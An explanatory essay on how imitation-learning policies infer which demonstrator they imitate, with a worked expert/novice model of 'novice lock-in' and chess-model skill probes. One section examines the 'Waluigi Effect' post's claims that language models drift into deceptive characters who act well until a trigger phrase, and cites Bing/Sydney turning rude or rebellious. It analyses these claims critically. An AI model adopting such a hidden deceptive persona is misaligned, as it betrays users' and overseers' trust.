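# How policies trained on many people infer whom they are imitating

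## Why predicting many people leads a policy to guess who is acting

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from records of someone else acting. The simplest form is behavior cloning, which trains a neural network on pairs of situations and the actions people took in them, so that it can predict the action from the situation. There is no reward signal, and the only measure of success is how well the network predicts. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits the method to Pomerleau's 1991 work. The people in the records are called demonstrators. The trained network is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action.

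Suppose a few hundred drivers let a logger run in their cars. Every tenth of a second, it records the state (the speed, the gap to the car ahead and the position in the lane) and the action (what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel). A policy trained on these logs can predict a human driver's next action by outputting probabilities for it. The policy can also drive. In that case, a computer draws an action from the probabilities, the car carries it out, and the policy receives the new state and outputs the next set of probabilities. An episode in which the policy drives is called a rollout. Most of the problems arise because the past actions recorded in a rollout are the policy's own.

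*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that most imitation algorithms treat every demonstration as the work of an optimal policy. Logs from a few hundred drivers don't fit this assumption, because some drivers hang back and some tailgate. The logs also don't record each driver's style, so style is a latent variable, a factor that shaped the data but is missing from it.

### What the present state leaves out

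Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, built a small artificial version of the problem by simulating an oval racetrack with four classes of driver. Passive drivers have a target speed of 10 meters per second and a minimum gap of 5 meters to the car ahead. Aggressive drivers have a target speed of 30 meters per second and a minimum gap of 1 meter. Tailgaters are slow (15 meters per second) but follow as closely as aggressive drivers, and speeders are fast but leave a larger gap. The training data did not include the class labels.

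At 20 meters per second on an empty road, a passive driver slows down and a speeder accelerates. A policy whose only input is the current state has to account for both. If its output is a single bell curve over accelerations, as it was in this experiment, the curve is centered somewhere between the two, on a behavior that neither driver shows. A more flexible output could have separate peaks for braking and accelerating, but the policy would then choose between them afresh at every step of a rollout.

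The current state gives some evidence about who is acting. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) writes the state-only policy as an average over all the policies that produced the data, each weighted by its probability given the current state. For example, a car already moving at 30 meters per second probably does not have a passive driver. But a single state is weak evidence, especially in heavy traffic, where everyone drives at the speed of the car in front.

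A history-conditioned policy also takes in earlier parts of the episode. Morton and Kochenderfer compared a state-only network with three others: a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) that first processed five seconds of earlier states, a network that received a style code inferred by a second network, and an "oracle" that received the true class. They measured the divergence between accelerations in rollouts and those of the simulated drivers. The state-only network had the highest divergence, at 0.408, compared with 0.201 for the recurrent network, 0.235 for the inferred-style network and 0.227 for the oracle. On the distribution of speeds, however, the recurrent network did slightly worse than the state-only one. The inferred-style network and the oracle predicted each car's speed best, but this comparison favors the inferred-style network because its style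 code came from the same trajectory that the rollouts had to reproduce.

In another test, the researchers used a single network to simulate four drivers, changing only the style code. The cars started at around 20 meters per second on an empty road. Five seconds later they were doing about 10, about 15 or close to 30 meters per second, depending on the code.

### The mixture formula

Suppose each demonstrator belongs to some type k and stays that type for the whole episode. Write s for the present state, h for the history up to and including s, and a for the next action. The best possible prediction is then a mixture:

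P(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) × P(a | k, s)

The second factor, P(a | k, s), is what a driver of type k does in this state. The first, P(k | h), is the posterior: the probability that the driver is of type k, given everything so far. The formula multiplies the two for each type and adds up the results. (It assumes that each type reacts to the present state alone. For demonstrators who themselves rely on memory, h takes the place of s in the second factor.)

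Bayes' rule supplies the posterior:

P(k | h) ∝ P(k) × P(a₁ | k, s₁) × P(a₂ | k, s₂) × …

The posterior probability of type k is calculated by taking that type's share of the data, which is the prior, and multiplying it by the probability that a driver of type k would have taken each action so far. The results are then rescaled so that they add up to one across all types. Stopping at a red light hardly changes the posterior because nearly every type does it, whereas driving 1 meter behind another car on an open road changes it a lot. The probabilities of what happens on the road after each action cancel out, provided they are the same whoever takes the action.

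Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a mixture's weights shift with each observation, so the same formula gives a bland average at the start of an episode and something close to one particular driver later on. They also show that, compared with a predictor that knew the type all along, the mixture's total extra loss over an episode of any length is at most the negative logarithm of that type's prior. For a type that makes up one percent of the data, this limit is about 4.6 in natural-log units. The guarantee covers predictions, not identification of the type. If two types behave identically, observations never change their relative weights in the posterior, but the predictions are no worse as a result.

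### Why prediction error is enough

The network does not need to be told about types. Training lowers its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the driver took. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard argument. The average loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains even for the best predictor without access to the type, which training cannot remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving the network's predictions toward the true probability of each action given the history. Since drivers of various types produced the data, that true probability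 is the mixture. A network at the minimum loss therefore gives the same outputs as a program that computes a posterior over types, however the network computes them.

Leaving out the label even helps the network learn to infer who is acting. Ortega and colleagues observe that hiding the identity of whatever generated a sequence forces the network to use the earlier part of the sequence. If the network received the driver's class as an input, it would not need to make that inference.

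How strongly training pushes a policy to infer who is acting depends on the data. Access to the past lowers the minimum achievable loss by exactly the information the past adds to the present state about the next action. When drivers differ little in what they do next, telling them apart barely reduces the loss, and the policy may never learn to do it. Genewein and colleagues list other reasons a real network can fall short of the ideal: too little capacity, too little data, imperfect optimization, and inputs unlike those in training. The last matters most in rollouts, because the policy's own history may be unlike any that a human produced.

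The network need not store a list of people either. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. Only the counts matter, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads can share one memory state. They trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its internal states in two dimensions. The states formed nearly the same lattice of counts that the theory prescribes. By analogy, a driving policy could track just a few running quantities, such as how closely the car has been following and how hard it has been braking, and predict from those.

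*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early network built to characterize an agent from its past behavior. ("Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.) ToMnet reads a few past episodes of one unlabelled agent, compresses them into a short vector, and uses the vector to predict what the agent will do in a new maze. The weights act as the prior, since they hold what agents in general tend to do, and the vector acts as the posterior. In the simplest test, each agent chose among five moves with its own fixed probabilities, and ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact Bayesian answer.

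A harder test used three kinds of trained agent: blind ones, sighted ones without memory, and sighted ones with memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of them and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones. It inferred each new agent's kind from past behavior alone. It also separated the sighted, memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule. This structure became legible only after the researchers limited how much information the vector could hold. ToMnet had one advantage over a plain behavior-cloning network, because its designers had already sorted the past episodes by agent. It also only observed the agents, so its predictions never became part of the behavior it used as input.

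Good predictions alone do not prove that a network has inferred who is acting. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, trained several networks on unlabelled episodes from many policies and checked whether the networks' internal codes separated the policies. In their harder tests with a simulated hopping robot, the codes of history-conditioned networks separated the policies increasingly poorly as the data grew. They argue that such a network can still predict actions with low error by using local correlations, such as those between one action and the next.

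### Skill, style and knowledge

The type k has stood for anything that differs between demonstrators. Three sorts of difference behave differently enough to keep apart.

Types can be ranked by skill. Strong and weak chess players both want to win, but strong players find good moves more often, so a blunder is evidence of weakness. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found an estimate of the players' strength inside a network that had never been given a rating. Skill need not be a single number. *Imitating the Imperfect* models a demonstrator's overall expertise separately from their expertise in a particular situation, so it can represent someone who drives well on motorways but cannot park.

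At its finest grain, personal style is identity, the habits that distinguish one driver from another who is equally good. The evidence from real roads is mixed. In *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) assembled 975 hours of human driving by 465 people. Given five minutes of driving by a person absent from the training data, their best network could recognize that person's other drives with a score of 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.811 when they compared only stretches matched for vehicle model, situation, speed and following distance. Drivers therefore do have stable habits, but information about identity barely helped predict their motion. Giving a motion predictor the best identity code raised its error by 0.2 percent, and a code trained specifically for motion prediction cut the error by only 0.8 percent at a horizon of five seconds.

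These weak results are inconclusive because the baseline already had the last five seconds of driving as input, which may contain much of the useful information about style. The probabilities, which log loss measures, also improved more consistently than the point forecasts. In a separate result, a network given only the forward video recognized drivers as well as the best motion-based one (0.937), but its score dropped to 0.675 on matched stretches. It had probably learned largely to recognize the roads people use, so a driver's history may reveal where they drive as well as how.

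Third, demonstrators differ in what they know. A driver who has heard on the radio that a bridge is closed turns off early, and the log records the turn but not the broadcast. The driver's turn is good evidence about the bridge to someone watching, but a policy gets no evidence about the bridge from making the turn itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy that ignores this difference draws false conclusions about the world.

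### When the policy takes the wheel

In a rollout, the formula stays the same while the history fills up with the policy's own actions. In the ideal case, the agent acts as one consistent person. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a policy which matches the data's action probabilities exactly will produce rollouts with the same distribution as the recorded episodes. The proof assumes that such a policy would itself generate the recorded histories, and private knowledge of the bridge would break this assumption. When the result holds, each rollout looks like one person because one person produced each recorded episode. The first few actions are close to a random draw from the whole population. Each action raises the weight of the types likely to take it, and the policy chooses later actions using the updated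 weights.

Actual systems can fall short of this. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), a policy learned from simulated drivers of four styles by trying to make its driving indistinguishable from theirs. It kept to a style for about ten seconds and then drifted toward an average driver. A variant with a style code, inferred from earlier driving, stayed closest to the originals over 30 seconds. Neither policy is plain behavior cloning, so the result shows only that a policy can fail to keep to one style.

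Early mistakes might also commit the agent to acting like a novice. After a mistake, the car would be in a situation that many bad drivers have been in, and the policy would accurately predict what a bad driver does next. Taking that action would then give the policy more evidence that a bad driver is at the wheel. This differs from a well-known weakness of behavior cloning, in which small errors carry the car into situations that no demonstrator ever recorded, such as driving off the road, where the policy's output is unreliable.

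## A worked model with one expert and one novice

In a small enough example, we can calculate how much an early mistake matters. The example below and its numbers are invented.

Two people play a game in which every move is either correct or an error. The expert errs on 2 percent of moves and the novice on 20 percent, and one move has no influence on the next. Each supplied half of the recorded games, and the records don't include names. A policy learns to predict the next move from the game so far, and we assume at first that it does this perfectly. The mixture formula has only two types, so the posterior is a single number, the probability that the player is the expert.

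### What one error does

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of "expert" divided by the probability of "novice". Before the first move the odds are 1. Each move multiplies them by the chance that the expert would have made it, divided by the chance that the novice would have:

- an error multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1
- a correct move multiplies the odds by 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225

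If the first move is an error, the probability of "expert" drops from 50 to 9.1 percent, which is odds of 1 to 10. It then takes twelve correct moves in a row to bring the probability back above 50 percent. It is 48.2 percent after the eleventh and 53.3 percent after the twelfth.

One error outweighs eleven correct moves because both players usually move correctly, but the novice makes errors ten times as often as the expert.

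This only looks like a bias against the expert. Conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability theory, requires a present belief to equal the average of the beliefs one might hold after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. The essay *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that one can still predict the direction in which a belief will probably move. Its example is someone who already mostly believes a universal law. Nearly every observation will raise their confidence a little, but a counterexample, which they think unlikely, would destroy it.

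The expert-and-novice game works the same way. Suppose an observer starts at even odds. The next move has an 89 percent chance of being correct, which would raise the probability of "expert" by 5.06 percentage points, and an 11 percent chance of being an error, which would lower that probability by 40.9 points. Multiplied by their chances, the rise and the fall each come to 4.5 points, so they cancel. The observer can therefore be 89 percent sure that the next move will raise the probability of "expert" and still expect no change on average.

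### A perfect predictor reproduces the population

Now let the policy play. At each move it draws from its own prediction, adds the result to the history and updates. The probability of "expert" is then a martingale, which means a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. (A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.) Write p for the present probability of "expert", E(a) and N(a) for the chances that the expert and the novice make move a, and m(a) = p × E(a) + (1 − p) × N(a) for the policy's own chance of making it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as p × E(a) / m(a), so its expected value is

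Σₐ m(a) × [p × E(a) / m(a)] = p × Σₐ E(a) = p

The m(a) cancels because the policy draws its moves from the same probabilities that it uses to update. The same cancellation happens across a whole game, so the product of the policy's move probabilities is half the expert's probability of playing that game plus half the novice's. The rollouts therefore have the same distribution as if someone had tossed a coin before the first move to choose one of the two players, then let that player play the whole game.

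*Shaking the foundations*, by Ortega and colleagues, makes this point for a single move: drawing an action from the mixture is equivalent to drawing the latent variable (here, who is playing) and then an action from the matching policy. Over many moves, the policy's behavior is equivalent to a single coin toss between the players only if it also counts its own earlier moves as evidence about who is playing. If it treated them as interventions, which carry no such evidence, it would keep giving each player a probability of 50 percent and err on 11 percent of moves throughout, unlike either person in the data.

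As a game goes on, the probability the policy assigns to "expert" approaches either 0 or 100 percent. Its average across rollouts must stay at 50 percent, so half of the rollouts end up imitating the expert and half the novice.

How long this takes depends on whether the policy is becoming the expert or the novice. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so a correct move adds 0.203 to the log-odds and an error subtracts 2.303. Expert play therefore adds 0.98 × 0.203 − 0.02 × 2.303 = 0.153 per move on average. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19, or log-odds of 2.94, which takes about 20 expert moves (15 if none are errors). Novice play subtracts 0.298 per move on average, so about 10 novice moves bring the probability of "expert" down to 5 percent. The policy settles on the novice about twice as fast as on the expert, but it does not settle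 on the novice more often.

### Novice lock-in

Eleven percent of rollouts begin with an error. In those, the policy's chance of erring on the second move is 18.4 percent, compared with 10.1 percent in rollouts that begin with a correct move. Each further error lowers the probability the policy assigns to "expert" and brings its error rate closer to the novice's 20 percent. This is novice lock-in, in which mistakes in the history make the policy act like a novice, and the mistakes it then makes strengthen its inference that it is imitating one.

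For a perfect predictor, lock-in is faithful imitation. The martingale result holds from any starting point, so 9.1 percent of the rollouts that open with an error still end as the expert. Expert games with a bad first move therefore make up 1 percent of all rollouts, and novice games with a bad first move make up 10 percent. The recorded games have the same proportions, since each player contributes half of them and the expert opens badly in 2 percent of games and the novice in 20 percent. The policy therefore suits someone who wants a realistic sample of human games but not someone who wants only expert play, because it plays like a novice in half of all rollouts and in about ten of every eleven that open with an error.

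The history need not come from the policy. A person can supply the first 20 moves and let the policy continue:

| Errors in the 20 supplied moves | Probability of "expert" | Policy's error rate on the next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 82.5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 19.5% |

Most of the change in the probability that the player is the novice happens between one error and three. In about 1 of every 5 attempts, the novice makes exactly three errors in 20 moves. The expert does so in about 1 of every 150, so a policy that continues such a history as a novice is making a good guess. It would then take 18 more correct moves in a row to return to even odds. The position of the errors within the 20 moves doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

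The top row suggests a remedy. A clean history shifts the policy toward imitating the expert about as strongly as a bad one shifts it toward the novice, so a user who can choose the opening moves can largely determine which player the policy imitates. This only works where someone can write the history, which is easier with a chess game than with a car already on the road.

### When the policy plays worse than the expert

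Real networks don't predict perfectly, and expert moves are probably harder to copy than novice ones. Suppose the policy makes the same inferences as before, but errs at some rate e higher than 2 percent when it plays as the expert. It still errs at 20 percent when it plays as the novice, and it mixes the two when it is unsure which one it is imitating. Training doesn't adjust the inference for the policy's extra errors, because the recorded games contain only human play, in which an expert errs on 2 percent of moves.

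While the policy is playing as the expert, its log-odds now change on average by

0.203 × (1 − e) − 2.303 × e

per move. At an error rate of 2 percent this is the 0.153 from before. At 5 percent it has halved to 0.078, and at about 8.1 percent it reaches zero. A player who errs on 8.1 percent of moves leaves a record that, in the long run, fits the expert and the novice equally well.

Above that rate, the policy can't keep playing as the expert. Suppose its expert play has an error rate of 10 percent, which is closer to the expert's 2 percent than to the novice's 20. Its log-odds of "expert" still fall by about 0.05 per move on average, whatever their starting value. From a 99 percent probability of "expert", reaching even odds takes on the order of a hundred moves, and the fall speeds up along the way because the error rate rises as that probability drops. Once the policy plays as the novice,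 the drift is −0.298 per move, which keeps it there. Lucky runs of correct moves can delay the switch, but the policy eventually plays as the novice in every rollout.

When the expert-play error rate is below 8.1 percent, expert play can sustain itself, but fewer rollouts reach it. The terms in the martingale proof no longer cancel, because the policy now makes its moves with different probabilities from the ones it uses to update. With an expert-play error rate of 5 percent, the policy errs on 12.5 percent of moves at even odds instead of 11 percent, and the expected probability of "expert" after one move is 49.3 percent instead of 50. This small loss recurs at every move while the identity is undecided. In a numerical solution of this case, about 28 percent of rollouts end as the expert, down from half without the three extra errors per hundred expert moves.

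So a policy that sometimes locks into novice play may be working as intended. Its novice-like rollouts suggest imperfect learning only if their share of all rollouts exceeds the share of novices in the data.

The obvious fix is to copy the expert more accurately, but different data can also help. Suppose the recorded expert had erred on 5 percent of moves. One error would then leave the probability of "expert" at 20 percent instead of 9.1, and the threshold would rise from 8.1 to about 11 percent. When demonstrators sometimes err and then keep playing well, the policy can err more often and still keep playing well.

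### The Waluigi argument

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a much-discussed 2023 forum post about language models, makes the stronger claim that a simulated character can drift in only one direction. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the post describes it in terms close to the mixture formula, where the types are the authors and characters that could have produced the text so far.

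The post calls a well-behaved character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters. In its running example, a chatbot's prompt shows it declaring that it hates croissants. The speaker might be sincere, or he might love croissants but live under a tyranny that polices what people eat for breakfast, and so say what the police want to hear.

The Waluigi effect proper is the claim that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later post, separates this from two other claims in the original post. The first, which it names the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture, is that waluigis are attractor states that the model falls into and doesn't leave. The second is that training on human ratings will fail to remove deceptive waluigis. Of the three claims, only the conjecture is about drift, so it is the only one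 that can be tested against the two-player calculation.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that any conversation will end in a waluigi if it goes on long enough, because there is some chance of a bad line at every step. A luigi never behaves badly, so a single bad line rules it out for good. Good lines never rule out a waluigi, because it may be pretending.

If the expert in the two-player model has an error rate of zero, one error permanently sends the probability of "expert" to zero, while a correct move only multiplies the odds by 1.25. The argument's premises all hold here, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Half of all rollouts still play as the expert forever, because the martingale result doesn't depend on the error rates. The argument leaves out the fact that each correct move makes the next error less likely. The chances of a first error shrink fast enough that they add up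 to only one half over an endless game.

Readers of the post made the same objection in its comments. One proposed a luigi that always outputs A and a waluigi that outputs A or B with equal chance. If both start out equally likely, each A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi, and the probability of ever seeing a B approaches but never exceeds 50 percent. Another compared a program that outputs only zeros with one that outputs random bits, and concluded that a Bayesian reasoner sampling one bit at a time gets the same distribution as someone who picks a program at the start and sticks with it. In reply, the post's author called the original argument "sloppy".

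Several commenters thought the conclusion could still hold because a language model's memory is limited. The model can use only a bounded stretch of text, so evidence for the luigi can't accumulate forever. If the model in the A-and-B example can use only the last ten outputs, the probability of the waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B is then at least 1 in 2,050 per output, so the average wait for one is at most about 2,050 outputs. If a waluigi also keeps outputting B once it has started, the model must eventually get stuck outputting B.

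This repair is valid, but it relies on a luigi that never slips and a waluigi that never behaves well again. The expert sometimes errs and the novice often plays correctly, so a policy that remembers only the last 20 moves can drift either way. A player with the novice's error rate produces 20 correct moves in a row about once in 430 moves, and a policy with only those moves in memory would assign a 98.3 percent probability to the expert. Forgetting therefore makes identity less stable in both directions, and novice lock-in in this version is long but not permanent. In the comments, the post's author also backed away from the claim of inevitability, pointing out that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly.

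The author's other defense was that training has already removed the waluigis that give themselves away easily, and the ones that remain behave perfectly until a particular phrase sets them off. In that case, even a long polite conversation is no evidence against them. But by the martingale result, a perfect predictor still turns into a hidden waluigi no more often than such characters appear in texts that begin the same way. That frequency depends on the training data, and the commenters were mostly guessing about it. One thought that stories in which a good character turns out to have been pretending are much more common than stories of reform. Another pointed out that villains do get redeemed and that authors often write inconsistent characters.

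As evidence, the post cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude or rebellious and was never seen to turn polite again. This is weak support for the conjecture. The conversations came from a list of examples of the chatbot behaving badly, so they can't show how often this happened. The failure to turn back also doesn't distinguish the conjecture from faithful imitation, since a perfect predictor would rarely recover after a rude reply either. A better test would compare how often the chatbot's conversations become rude or rebellious with how often similar human texts do.

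Under this calculation, the conjecture could still come true if the model learns imperfectly. If a model playing the polite character is rude more often than polite people are, its lapses become evidence that it is not playing that character, and above some rate of lapses every long conversation ends badly. One commenter suggested training on conversations in which the assistant corrects itself after small deviations and never turns into its opposite. In the two-player model, this resembles adding expert games that contain errors, which raised the threshold from 8.1 to 11 percent.

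### What two fixed players leave out

A real player's level varies, as when a tired expert plays badly for a while and then recovers. Suppose each player has a 1 percent chance, before every move, of switching to the other's level of play. The probability of "expert" for the next move then always stays between 1 and 99 percent, however long the history. A perfect predictor would switch levels about as often as people do.

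People also learn during an episode. If novices improve as they play, an error on move 3 is a poor predictor of play on move 60, and a late correct move is weaker evidence of an expert than an early one. A policy that has learned this pattern would improve over a rollout even if it started out playing like a novice.

With only two types, the policy's error rate can settle only at 2 percent or 20 percent. Real populations contain every level in between, so an error lowers the estimate of skill slightly instead of replacing one type with the other. Each rollout of a perfect predictor would still settle at one level, and those levels would be distributed as they are in the population. A policy with excess errors has no single threshold in this case. Its skill can decline gradually, as its record at each level comes to resemble that of slightly weaker players.

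Moves also differ in difficulty, which may matter most in practice. If a position is so hard that the expert errs 30 percent of the time and the novice 60 percent, an error halves the odds that the player is the expert, and the probability falls from 50 to 33 percent. If the position is so easy that the expert errs once in a thousand tries and the novice once in fifty, an error lowers the probability from 50 to 4.8 percent. To judge skill well, a policy has to weigh each mistake by the position in which it occurred, because counting errors alone can give a badly wrong estimate.

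## Chess models that estimate the players' skill

Chess is useful for studying this inference because players' skill is easy to measure. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its games with the players' ratings, which are numbers calculated from their results. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Engines (chess programs far stronger than any human) can also evaluate each move.

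Karvonen trained two networks, built like language models, on 16 million Lichess games. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The games were plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the only task was to predict the next character. The networks received no board, rules or ratings. They still learned to play, and 99.8 percent of the larger network's moves were legal. Memorized games can't explain this, because every game in a random sample of 100 that it played had departed from the training data by the tenth turn (one move by each side).

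The mixture formula applies directly to these networks, with the players' strength as the hidden type.

### Reading the estimate with a probe

As the network processes a game, each layer outputs a vector of 512 numbers, called activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and uses it to classify the game by the players' skill. Researchers fit the weights on games with known ratings and leave the network unchanged. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if the probe also works on new games, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to estimate skill.

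Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35, because skill is hard to judge early in a game. The average error was 150 points, but it was only 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Most players in the data are rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is usually close.

A second probe classified White as rated either below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 88.6 percent on the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks of the same sizes were right 69.3 and 70.2 percent of the time, respectively, presumably because random weights still preserve some information about the text of the game. Training added about 21 percentage points for the larger network. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 makes the task much easier, so the result shows only a coarse estimate of skill.

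The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer. Similar probes for the contents of each square peaked at about layer 12 of 16, with 99.6 percent accuracy. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board state and some candidate moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which candidate it outputs.

### Changing the estimate

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about skill, but the network might not use it. To find out, Karvonen changed the activations and measured the effect on play.

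The method starts with 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Karvonen averaged the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 for each group and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Features common to both groups mostly cancel, and what remains is a skill vector, a direction in the activations that separates strong play from weak. While the network plays, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations in several layers:

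x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activation, v is the skill vector and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α pushes the activations toward those typical of strong players' games, and a negative α does the opposite. If α is too large, the network outputs illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept it small enough for over 98 percent of moves to stay legal. The program applied the change at every character, and the change worked at all stages of the game even though the vector came from turns 25 to 35. A vector built from the probe's own weights worked nearly as well.

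The opponent was Stockfish, a leading engine, at its weakest setting (level 0, roughly 1300 Elo). Each configuration played 5,000 games from the normal starting position and 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives win rates in percent, counting each draw as half a win.

| Network and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
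| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In games from the normal starting position, subtracting the vector ruins the play of both networks, while adding it helps only a little. Karvonen suggests that the gain is small because the average player in the data is rated 1690, which is already above the networks' own ability, so pushing them to predict the moves of even stronger players improves their play little.

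### Twenty random moves

Starting games with random moves cut the larger network's win rate against Stockfish from 69.6 to 16.7 percent. Both sides' opening moves are random, so they damage Stockfish's position as well as the network's, and a worse position can't be the main reason for the drop. The network must be playing worse relative to Stockfish than it normally does.

Karvonen's explanation is that the network infers that the players are novices and continues the game as novices would. Human experts almost never play 20 moves that look random, so by Bayes' rule such an opening should make the network's estimate of the players' skill very low. Another possible explanation is that the positions are unfamiliar. Random moves leave pieces on squares they rarely occupy in human games, and a network trained on human games may predict poorly in such positions whatever it infers about the players.

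Three results favor the first explanation. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. Subtracting the skill vector in games with a normal start gave a win rate of 11.9 percent, so a change in this one direction can lower the win rate as much as the random moves did. Adding the vector after a random start, with no retraining, raised the larger network's win rate to 43.2 percent, which recovered half of the 53 points it had lost. The smaller network recovered 46 percent of its loss. If the network had been unable to interpret the positions, adding the vector should have helped little.

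None of these results is conclusive. The probe was trained on human games and can classify skill only as "low" or "high", so its output after random moves is an extrapolation. Karvonen chose the strength of the subtraction for its effect on play, so it may lower the skill estimate further than 20 random moves do. A vector that favors good moves might also help in strange positions even if a low estimate didn't cause the poor play, particularly since the network has more room to improve there. The half of the lost performance that wasn't recovered could be due to unfamiliar positions or to a vector that corrects the estimate imperfectly.

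A more direct experiment would measure how far the random moves shift the activations along the skill vector, then reverse that exact shift. If play recovered fully, the model's inference that it is imitating a novice would account for the whole drop in playing strength.

Karvonen's test also doesn't show whether a network's own mistakes can lead it to play like a novice, because all 20 bad moves were chosen at random. In the lock-in calculation with one expert and one novice, the policy's own errors caused the lock-in, and these are fewer and less absurd than random moves. Testing this would mean running the probe on ordinary games that the network plays and checking whether the probe's skill estimate falls after the network blunders, and whether its later moves then get worse than the position alone would explain.

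We also don't know whether the estimate recovers later in the game. Karvonen does not report the turn at which the probe was read in the random-start games. If the estimate stayed low through 20 turns of sensible play, that would suggest lock-in. If it rose steadily, the low win rate might reflect mistakes the network made in the first few turns after the random moves, when it was still playing as a novice. The win rate can't distinguish these cases because it covers the whole game.

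### How much one game reveals

How easily a network's own errors could lead it to play like a novice depends on how much ordinary moves reveal about a player's skill. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) trained a network to estimate both players' ratings from a single game. Unlike Karvonen's networks, it had the ratings as training targets. They used 1.2 million Lichess games and kept a fifth of them for testing.

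Guessing the average rating for everyone gives an average error of 346 points. Given only the moves of a whole game, the network had an average error of 239 points, about a third less. Adding the players' remaining clock time reduced the error to 182 points, so players 200 points apart remain hard to distinguish.

The network's accuracy also depends on the speed of the game. In rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 25 minutes, the moves alone reduced the error from 305 to 207. In the fastest games, where each player has seconds for the whole game, the network's error with the moves alone was 269, worse than the 250 from guessing the average. Omori and Tadepalli expected something like this, because hurried play is closer to random and reveals less about skill.

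In one example, White, rated 1224, moved a knight to a square where a bishop could take it for free, and the estimate of White's rating dropped from 1255 to 1241. This effect is much smaller than that of one error in the two-player model, as expected when players come in every strength. Players near 1250 also leave pieces undefended fairly often, so one more instance is only weak evidence of a lower rating. The example may understate the effect because the network is bidirectional. It processes each game both forward and backward, so its estimate before the blunder could already reflect later moves.

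In another example, a very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network estimated both ratings at about 1460, close to the average in its training data. Omori and Tadepalli point out that this data included few games between players rated so highly. An imitation policy could fail in the same way, since it can only infer types of player that it learned to recognize in training.

These figures make it unlikely that one ordinary mistake would cause a chess network to play like a novice from then on. But if the network plays somewhat below the level it is imitating, it will keep making more mistakes than players at that level, and this might still lead it to novice play, as in the two-player calculation.

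### The same board after a different history

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same chess position. The cleanest way to tell whether a network plays badly because it infers a novice or because the position is unfamiliar would therefore be to keep the position fixed and vary only the moves that led to it. One history could consist of sensible moves and the other of blunders that neither side punished. If the network played worse after the second history, the position could not be the reason. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to do exactly this. The closest ones vary how much history a model receives, but not the quality of the moves in it.

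*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a family of models that predict human moves from the board and the players' ratings. In a small version with 5 million parameters, adding the seven previous positions raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, and adding 31 brought no further gain. The improvement shrank steadily as the players' ratings rose.

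A larger effect comes from Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*. Otter also receives ratings, and adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy from 47.61 to 52.85 percent on the same 1.1 million test positions. The gain was between 5.0 and 5.4 points in every rating group, which conflicts with the pattern in Maia-3. Part of it probably makes up for a weak starting point. Without history, Otter was more than five points less accurate than the published figure for Maia-2, an earlier model that uses only the board and the ratings, and with history it still fell slightly short. (Information about the clock then took Otter past Maia-2, to 55.23 percent.)

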